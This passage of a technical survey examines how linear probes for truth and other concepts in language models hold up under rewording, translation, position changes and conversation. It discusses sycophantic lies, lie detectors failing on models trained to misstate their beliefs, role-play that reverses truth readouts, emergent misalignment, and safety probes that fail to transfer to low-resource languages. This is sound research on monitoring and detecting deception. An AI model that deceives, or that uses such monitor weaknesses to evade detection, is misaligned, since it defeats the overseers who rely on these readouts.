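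In controls run by Poulis and colleagues, prefixing the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright" also turned the direction, though by less, and didn't improve transfer in the same way. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. The effect therefore depends on the whole prompt, including the cue that a reply comes next. The probe may partly be detecting the answer the model is about to give, as in the medical test.

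### Misspellings and unusual word order

Ordinary rewording is harder to test than negation because a paraphrase may change the meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided paraphrases for this reason in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They tested ten models from four families on statements they had altered by adding typos and stray punctuation, using Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), translating, or negating.

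To compare these changes on one scale, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Probes for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. The more that typos, stray punctuation and Yoda's word order raised perplexity, the further the AUROC fell.

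Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on that same version, rather than testing whether one probe transferred to the others. A change of direction alone would therefore not have lowered the score. They took the decline as evidence that the models' knowledge itself is fragile. The probes' scores declined at much the same rate on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

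However, the AUROC may also have fallen because the damaged text contains less information, as when a typo makes the name of a city unreadable. Haller and colleagues did not report an upper limit for comparison, such as how well people could judge the damaged statements. Yoda's word order is the best evidence here because it keeps every word intact. The decline also varied greatly between models. It was steepest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and almost absent for a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which weakens the claim that the problem affects all models.

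Negation hardly affected their nonlinear probe, so Haller and colleagues attributed earlier failures to the probes and not to the models. Bao and colleagues had blamed the models for the same failures. The example with two numbers shows how both results can arise. At its early layer, a probe trained only on negated statements would have the weights (2, −4) and label them all correctly, while the probe trained on affirmative statements would get them all wrong. The model contains the information in both cases, but not along one direction. (Whether a statement is negated seems easy to read across languages, since *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes for negation transfer between most language pairs.)

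### Kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model represents different kinds of truth in the same way. They used five kinds of statement, which were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), empirical, logical and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They had chosen the layer for its performance across these same five kinds, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

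The probes failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- Sycophantic lies. The model first answered a science question correctly by its own lights. It then saw the question again from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and it switched to that answer.
- Lies against expectation. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues then counted true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones.

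In the second set, the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction to pretend must have disturbed the readout.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But the joint probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary text and below them when the model is pretending. It therefore doesn't measure literal truth, and may measure something closer to whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

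Joint training also can't show that the model uses one representation, as the example of English and French truth stored in two separate numbers illustrated. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be a sum of narrower ones, and their steering experiment supports this possibility. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model usually favoured correct answers slightly more, but pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less.

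They found the narrower directions by removing the general ones from the activations and training new probes on what was left. Each new probe worked on its own kind of statement and was close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased whatever predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not others, which suggests that the kinds fall into groups that share directions.

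Chat training seems to increase the separation. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### One direction or several

For simple facts, the evidence suggests that models represent truth along one direction, at least in later layers. Probes have transferred without retraining from numbers to Spanish words, from sums to cities, and from affirmative statements to negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that even in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single direction encodes truth for facts the model has learned, and further dimensions add nothing.

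"Universal" is too strong a word beyond simple facts, because probes fail to transfer when the model has to count or do several steps of arithmetic, and when it lies to please a user. As a remedy, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed training one probe on more than 40 datasets. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, this probe transferred well across tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere. Like joint training on English and French, this approach is useful for building a monitor but gives weaker evidence that the model itself treats truth consistently.

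Several partly shared directions fit the results better. They explain why some transfers succeed completely and others fail, even with the same probe. But almost any pattern of successes and failures is compatible with some arrangement of shared directions, so the idea is testable only when it predicts which transfers will fail. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine comes close to doing this, but it needs a trained probe for each kind of statement, so it can't predict the result for a kind that nobody has labelled.

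Lies and role-play remain the hardest cases. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when right and wrong answers came from the same character. (Truth readouts can also reverse in the course of an ordinary conversation.)

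*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with two billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed.

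## Changes of language

Nearly all the truth experiments above used English statements. To check whether a model treats a concept consistently across languages, a tester can train a probe in each language, test it on every language, and put the scores in a transfer matrix. The rows are training languages and the columns are test languages, so the diagonal shows how well each probe works in its training language.

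### Reading the transfer matrix

Here are some made-up accuracies for a truth probe, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | English | French | Japanese | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Welsh | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The English probe gets only 0.55 on Japanese, while a probe trained on Japanese gets 0.93. So probes can detect truth in both languages, but not with the same weights and threshold.

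The English probe's similarly low score of 0.52 on Welsh is not evidence of inconsistency, because even a probe trained on Welsh does no better than guessing. This may be because the model doesn't know Welsh, the translations are poor, or the tester has too few examples. The scores in the Welsh row are also uninformative, since the Welsh probe learned nothing that could carry over to other languages.

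Successful transfer from English would still be informative. If the English probe scored 0.85 on Welsh while the Welsh probe stayed at 0.51, truth would clearly be readable from the model's activations on Welsh text, and the Welsh probe's low score would probably be due to its training data.

One way to allow for the diagonal is to calculate how much of the above-chance accuracy a probe keeps:

share kept = (transfer accuracy − 0.5) / (test language's diagonal accuracy − 0.5).

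For the English probe, this figure is 91% on French and 12% on Japanese. On Welsh it is 200%, which shows that the comparison is not valid for that language.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports a real case like the Japanese one. Detectors of made-up answers, trained on English activations from four models, did significantly worse in other languages than detectors trained on those languages. Training on all the languages together largely closed the gap.

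### Grammar in 17 languages

Rahbar filled in a matrix for 17 languages, which includes 272 ordered pairs of different languages. The model was XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rahbar trained each probe to distinguish correct sentences from copies with an error in subject–verb agreement, like "the dogs barks".

Transfer fell with typological distance, a measure of how much two languages' grammars differ (r = −0.66). The probes for Hindi (accuracy 0.375), Urdu (0.433), Turkish (0.493) and Arabic (0.497) failed even in their own languages, which are four of the five that differ most from the rest. Across all 17 languages, probes' accuracy in their own language also fell with distance (r = −0.74), so unreliable probes could have produced at least part of the trend in transfer.

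We can't tell how large that part is. The correlation is weaker without the four languages, but leaving them out also removes many of the largest distances, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. With only 13 languages left, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to +0.18.

Differences in the amount of training data don't explain the four failures. Sixteen of the probes had 180 training examples each, and the Basque probe reached an accuracy of 0.755 with only 163.

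Rahbar also tested steering by adding each language's probe direction to the activations while the model processed sentences in that language or another one. He measured the difference in log-probability between the correct sentence and the faulty one. Compared with random directions of the same size, a language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 on average, making the correct sentence about 500 times more likely relative to the faulty one. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85, or about 17 times, and beat the random directions in 223 of the 272 language pairs.

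Even the directions from the four failed probes improved agreement in other languages on average. A probe can therefore fail as a classifier even though its direction affects how the model handles agreement. This is another reason not to treat a failed diagonal as proof that the model lacks the concept.

The steering advantage seemed to shrink with distance (r = −0.22), but the trend was not significant when Rahbar shuffled the languages to see how often chance would produce one like it (p = 0.155). Treating the 272 pairs as independent gives a p-value of 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of the results. The trend in probe transfer remained significant in the same shuffling test (p = 0.0001).

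### Negation in four languages

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* also used steering. For each language (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), the researchers took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the difference between their activations. While a model translated a sentence, they added two, four or six times this average to its activations, which should insert a "not", or subtracted it, which should remove one. To count as a success, the translation also had to stay in the right language, make sense and keep the rest of its meaning.

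The experiments covered six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The direction found in English added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. In the three best models, it added negation in at least 93% of cases and removed it in at least 88% in every language other than English. Random directions typically had no effect.

The French direction transferred less well in Llama 3.1, the model with eight billion parameters. These are its success rates for removing negation:

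| Test language | With the language's own direction | With the French direction |
|---|---|---|
| French | 95% | 95% |
| English | 91% | 43% |
| Chinese | 96% | 49% |
| Vietnamese | 75% | 61% |

For English and Chinese, the loss is large compared with the diagonal. For Vietnamese, the language's own direction failed a quarter of the time, so less of the shortfall comes from transfer. The researchers reused the steering strength that had worked best for French, so an unsuitable strength may explain some of the losses.

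The success rate can be high even when two languages have different negation directions. The cosines between the directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. Suppose the French and English directions have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5, which puts them 60 degrees apart. Adding four times the French direction then moves the activation along the English direction by twice the usual difference between a plain sentence and a negated one, which may well be enough to change the translation.

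The English direction also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which was used to find it. In the three models tested, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Hindi and Arabic were two of Rahbar's failures, so those failures needn't reflect a general problem with how models represent the two languages.

### Safety probes in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer. It tested whether models with seven or eight billion parameters represent harmful requests the same way in English as in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, languages for which models have little training text. Probes trained on English separated safe from harmful English requests well.

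For each harmful request, native speakers prepared a corrected literal translation and a cultural rewriting that kept the intent but used phrasing natural to the community.

Let r_en be the average activation for harmful English requests minus the average for safe ones, and r the same difference in another language. The researchers calculated how much of the English difference the other language reproduced:

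retained share = (r_en · r) / (r_en · r_en).

A value of 100% would mean harmful requests move the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English. A negative value means they move the activations the opposite way. The table gives the results at layer 16, with the literal version before the cultural one.

| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
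| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Cultural rewriting changed the share by at most about three percentage points, so most of the loss was already present in the literal translations. The only clear exception to the poor transfer is Swahili in Llama. The Swahili direction has a cosine of 0.46 with the English direction, close to the lowest cosine between negation directions.

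However, the probes were trained only on English, so the matrix has one row and no diagonal entries for the African languages. The low figures could therefore mean either that the model barely understands Twi or that it represents harm in Twi along a different direction.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to their safety mechanisms. Their evidence is that the literal and cultural versions gave almost the same difference r, with cosines of at least 0.95. But they subtracted the same average of safe requests from both versions, and the versions share their subject matter, so the cosines could be high even if the models recognised only the topic. In Amharic, the tokenizer also splits words into many small pieces, which may distort the activations.

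In Mistral, the English probe gave fairly high harm scores to Swahili requests although the cosine was negative. Such scores are useful only if safe Swahili requests score lower.

The contrast with negation may come from the concept, the languages, or both. Ordinary text includes negation in every language, but models learn which requests to refuse mostly in English. This explanation fits earlier work, cited by Oppong and colleagues, that found a common refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training. But the negation experiments didn't include any of the four African languages, so the scarcity of those languages in the training text could also be the cause.

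### Truth outside English

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes in the same language they were trained on. They presented 1,500 claims in eight languages to eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared the models' own verdicts with those of the probes.

A three-billion-parameter Llama model's verdicts on the claims were close to chance in Arabic, with an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.857 in English. But a probe on its Arabic activations reached 0.871. Averaged over all models and the seven other languages, the probes scored 0.910 and the verdicts 0.823. As in earlier comparisons, the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples.

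Ahmad and colleagues suspected that truth lies along a different direction in Arabic than in English, and that the model's later layers don't read the Arabic direction properly. The rotated row of the earlier example with two-number activations shows this situation. To test the idea, they used half of the claims to compute a shift and a rotation that best matched the Arabic activations to the English ones. They then applied this correction at up to three layers while the model judged the other half.

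Rotating and shifting the activations raised the AUROC of the Arabic verdicts from 0.523 to 0.841. These operations can't add information about whether a claim is true, so the activations must already have contained it in a form that the later layers used badly. Across all models and languages, the rotation alone gave 74% of the full gain and the shift alone 43% (their effects overlap). A tester who corrected only for the shared shift between languages would therefore have missed much of the problem.

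The correction closed 75% of the average AUROC gap between English and the other languages. But of the claims that models judged correctly in English, the share they got wrong in another language fell only from 15.7% to 12.3%.

### Where factual answers diverge

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for the layer at which a model's answers to the same question in different languages diverge. They used about 2,600 facts with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and BLOOM, a small multilingual model. At each layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to words, to see which answers scored highest.

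Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 favoured "Ottawa" in English in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. This pattern was common. From about layer 12 to layer 28 of 32, the right answer rose in the ranking both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word fell as the model switched to that language. When the final answer was wrong, it usually overtook the right one during this switch.

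Wang and colleagues also compared activations across languages. In the middle layers, a question and its translation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But before layer 12, a question about the capital of Canada was about as similar to a question about the capital of Spain in another language as to its own translation. A high cosine at those layers shows only that the model represents both as the same kind of question. The two similarities diverged in later layers, when the model began to compute the specific answer.

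To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a single linear map for each language, fitted to questions the model answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, a net correction of about 15% of the wrong answers in each case. The other errors may have arisen in earlier layers, or the linear map may have been too crude to fix them. The researchers also concentrated on questions that the models answered correctly in English, so we can't use their analysis to estimate how often a model lacks the fact altogether.

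The choice of layer can therefore lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. A tester who reads Llama 2 at layer 20 might find the same answer in every language and pass the model, even though its users get different answers. If the tester instead compares whole activations in the last layers, the normal change of language might look like an inconsistency.

### The same answer from separate copies

A model can also give the same answer in two languages without using the same stored fact. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested for this by altering a model's weights so that it gave a chosen wrong answer in one language, then asking the same question in others. If two languages share a stored fact, the wrong answer should appear in both.

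One study used 13 languages and several models with seven billion parameters, and changed 500 known facts per language. In BLOOM, for pairs of languages with different scripts, the model knew 36% of one language's facts in the other as well, but only 8.4% of the changes carried over. Languages that share a script did much better, with figures of 55% and 38% in Mistral.

The direction of transfer mattered too. When a model recalled a fact in a language written in Cyrillic, it also recalled it in a language written in the Latin alphabet about 40% to 60% of the time. In the opposite direction, the figure was only 10% to 20%.

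The method's equivalent of the diagonal is whether a change carries over to paraphrases in the same language. A change that affects only one exact wording can't show whether languages share the fact. Three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87. But two of them link a new answer to the model's internal representation of the subject. If the Russian spelling of a name produces a different representation from the English one, the change may not carry over even if the two languages share later steps.

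This could also explain why Ifergan and colleagues found little sharing while Wang and colleagues found a lot. A model might retrieve Canada's capital from separate places for Chinese and English but represent the result in the same form in its activations. A probe in the middle layers would then find the same answer in both languages, even though the model has two copies of the fact and correcting one might leave the other wrong.

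### How much models share

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers split the activations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one concept. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These features triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

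This suggests that sharing increases with model size, but we can't infer from "more than twice" how much is shared in absolute terms. A tester also can't infer from general overlap whether a particular concept, such as truth, is among the shared features.

Later that year, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap also depends on the length of the text. They measured it as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. In matched English and French paragraphs, the overlap tended to be higher for the last sentences than for the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse, so the increase probably reflects a fuller understanding of the text and not just a build-up of irrelevant features. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. If they hold up, tests that use single short sentences, such as the Paris statement, may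 underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found representations shared across languages even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data. The features that select the output language were mostly in the final layers.

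Some similarity between languages would arise even without sharing. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models, each trained on separate texts in a single language. On the CKA measure described earlier, the average similarity between two models' activations was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for sentences paired at random. After a suitable rotation, the researchers could also put an English model's activation into a German model, which then usually gave the English model's answer to a factual question.

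Those models shared no weights, so a high CKA between English and French activations in one model is weak evidence that the model uses the same representation for both.

Sharing can also change the concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They placed 1,000 English concepts on scales such as red to white. Learning a second language moved the concepts more than restarting the English training with a different random seed did, and the effect was largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a scale depending on the second language.

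One of their examples is "wedding dress", which people may associate with white in one culture and red in another. A probe for "white" may therefore rightly give different readouts for the phrase and its Chinese translation, even if the translation is perfect.

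## Changes of position and of the preceding conversation

Unlike translation, moving a statement to page forty of a contract or placing it after a conversation keeps its words the same and changes only the text around it. Position is the simpler case, because a preceding conversation can legitimately change what the model should say.

### Moving one fact through a long prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a question and ten documents, only one of which gives the answer. A tester writes ten versions of the prompt, each with the useful document in a different position. The question, the other nine documents and the total length stay the same, so position should explain any difference in accuracy. Nelson Liu and colleagues used this design in *Lost in the Middle* and found that accuracy often dropped when the useful document was in the middle.

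Two differences summarise the results:

primacy = accuracy with the document at the start − accuracy with it in the middle

recency = accuracy with the document at the end − accuracy with it in the middle

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the useful document first, 50% with it in the middle and 58% with it last, its primacy is 10 percentage points and its recency is 8. The tester also runs a prompt without that document, to see how often the model still answers correctly, and a prompt with only that document, to see how well the model does without distractions.

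These scores don't show whether the model failed to find the document or found it and still gave a wrong answer. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used probes to distinguish these cases. Some of their prompts had 30 documents and a question. Others had 100 pairs of random codes, and the model had to supply the partner of a given code. At each layer, a linear probe read the activation at the last token and predicted which document or pair the model needed.

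In Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models, the probe at the best layer found the right item more often than the model gave the right answer, wherever the item was in the input. In the task with codes, the probe was almost perfect at some layer, even when the model gave a wrong code or replied that there was no match. Items in the middle of the input took more layers to locate. The model answered correctly less often when the probe did best at a later layer.

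The comparison favours the probe, which only had to pick one of 100 positions, while the model had to copy a long code exactly. Still, the test prompts contained entirely new codes and documents, so the probe can't have memorised them. The models probably located the right item in many cases where they answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the models had also retrieved its contents.

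### Current position curves

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) ran the ten-document test on 800 questions. They compared a transformer with two state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier positions. All three models had just under three billion parameters and were trained on the same text. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

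| Model | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) |
| State-space (Mamba) | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) |
| State-space (Mamba 2) | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) |

All three models did better with the document at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also showed a primacy effect, doing better with the document at the start than in the middle. Three larger models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, had a primacy effect of 4 to 8 points.

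Prompt layout mattered as much as model type. On 200 of the questions, a different template cut the transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. Asking the question both before and after the documents raised a state-space model's primacy from zero to 10.3 points. A position curve therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory, and they used small, mostly older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

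They also trained probes to tell whether the useful document was at an edge or in the middle. The probes beat a control with shuffled labels in both types of model, although only the transformer favoured the start. So being able to read position from the activations doesn't explain how position affects the answers. Behera and colleagues warn that such a probe doesn't show that the model stores or uses the answer's content. The same warning applies to the earlier probes for documents and codes.

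Some of the preference for recent text is unrelated to its meaning. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) slid a ten-word window along eight texts and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction. Each layer's pattern was almost identical across the texts and barely changed when the words were scrambled (r > 0.99). Later layers gave more weight to the most recent positions. This is partly inevitable, because the model predicts the next word from the final position's vector alone.

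None of these experiments tests whether a concept stays the same. The probes in the first two read the document's location, which ought to change when the document moves. To test this, a tester could put either "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Japan" into the contract, train a truth probe on versions with the statement on page one, and apply it to versions with the statement on page forty. Applying the probe at the statement's full stop would show whether position affects how the model represents the statement's truth, and applying it at the end of the prompt would show whether that information reaches the place where the answer begins.

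### A single premise

The simplest way to change the preceding text is to add a sentence or two. When Schouten and colleagues added premises, even a probe trained without premises responded strongly to them. On school science questions, its average readout for a proposed answer was 0.50 without premises. It rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

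That is roughly how a measure of truth in context should behave, but the same kind of probe did worse on descriptions of pictures. Supporting premises, such as the one about children playing in water, raised the average readout to 0.67. When the prompt said that the premise was incorrect, the readout rose to 0.71. Neither a model that accepts what the prompt asserts nor one that relies on its own estimate should produce that result. The probe may have responded partly to the subject matter that the two statements share. The researchers suspect that the dataset gives away some answers, since its labels can be partly predicted from the second statement alone.

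The truth readout of one sentence can also affect the readout of the next. When the researchers pushed a premise's activations towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the readout for answers that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. In another model, OLMo, training to follow instructions made the readout depend more on whether the prompt called the premise correct. A long conversation contains many such assertions, so their effects could accumulate.

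### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked a truth readout from one turn to the next, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the right answer and half with "no", so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

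They put each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the activation at that word. This let them compare the right and wrong answers whichever one the model would have chosen. They trained a logistic-regression probe on 90% of the generic questions and summarised its readouts with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factually correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. The sum is over all the questions. The margin is positive when correct answers score higher on average and negative when wrong answers do.

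| Question | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Margin | | | 4 |

The second question's scores are in the wrong order, but the total is still positive, so a positive margin doesn't rule out reversals on individual questions. Like AUROC, the margin also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

The researchers told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every correct answer. The prompt then gave two examples, including one in which the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the instruction alone, the probe separated right from wrong answers much less clearly. After the examples, the margin was negative, meaning that wrong answers scored higher than right ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way.

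When the user asked the model to reverse its answers, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe could have been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. To separate that answer from the true one, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data and kept the factual labels. The new probe had to use a direction that marked the truth whether or not the model was supposed to reverse its answers.

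### Longer conversations

They then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not written. One was a published discussion of a model's consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

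Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions about | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

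The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, since people disagree about how a model should answer questions about its own consciousness. The generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer by how well the probe classified held-out generic questions, including after the conversations they were about to test. However, the contrast between generic and topical questions appeared at all the later layers where the probe worked, so the choice of layer can't fully explain it.

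Several variations help to show what caused the reversal:

- **Gemma's own replies.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma respond. The readout changed in much the same way as with the replayed script.
- **An argument.** In a scripted debate, one model claimed to be conscious and another denied it. After a few turns, the readout went back and forth with the speaker.
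- **Self-criticism.** After the chakras conversation, the user said that it had been an evaluation, and the scripted reply criticised the earlier answers. The topical margin moved much of the way back but didn't become positive.
- **Science fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readout. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

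The difference between stories and conversations suggests that the model's role in the exchange matters, not just the subject. But there were only two stories, and the label "fiction" wasn't the only thing that set them apart, since the model itself made the strange claims in the conversations.

The evidence from other models is more limited. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Outside the Gemma family, Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Without any earlier text, that model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

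### Belief, role or faulty probe

There are at least three ways to explain such a reversal. The model may have changed its belief, in the sense that it now treats the false claim as true in whatever it does next. It may instead represent what is true according to the role it is playing. Or the probe may never have measured truth, but something that usually accompanies it, such as the answer that the prompt calls for. The explanations make different predictions:

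| Test | Belief changed | Role's view | Probe never measured truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the opposite role | Readout stays the same | Readout reverses | Depends on what the probe measures |
| Challenge the claim, or ask a question that depends on it | Model defends the claim and reasons from it | Model may drop the claim | No prediction |
| Train a new probe on cases where truth conflicts with the expected answer | New readout also reverses | New readout also reverses | New readout stays correct |

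In the debate, the readout changed with the speaker, which is evidence against a lasting change of belief. Lampinen and colleagues also prefer the role explanation. They cite the similar results from replayed and live conversations, but this evidence is weaker, since a model could in principle be persuaded by either kind of conversation.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested more directly for changes of belief. They had Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They then measured truth readouts for claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether.

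A prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it had little effect on the truth readout. False claims that the character would have accepted rose relative to other false claims on the same topics, but did not reach the range of true statements. The direction that separated accepted from rejected claims was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model can therefore represent a character's opinions separately from the truth.

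The researchers also trained models in several ways to see what deeper changes look like. One of these methods produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The results below are for Llama 3.3. The readout is scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

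| Training | Rise in readout for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the misaligned model was tested on different claims. Its 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. But a model trained only on answers in character usually backed down when told that many experts disagreed, as one would expect if it were just playing a part. Lampinen and colleagues didn't run such a challenge after their conversations, so a temporary change of belief remains possible in those conversations.

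**Training a better probe.** Von Klinski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of faulty probes. They placed both each model's normal, correct answer and its false answer in character after the character's prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal which was which. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3.

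| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Some of its training prompts instructed the model always to answer "No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, with "Yes" labelled as the truthful answer. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising after such training. The result for characters is more impressive because the training data contained none. The probe could still detect the model's default view of the facts while the model was playing a conspiracy theorist, whereas several older probes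 had been measuring something else.

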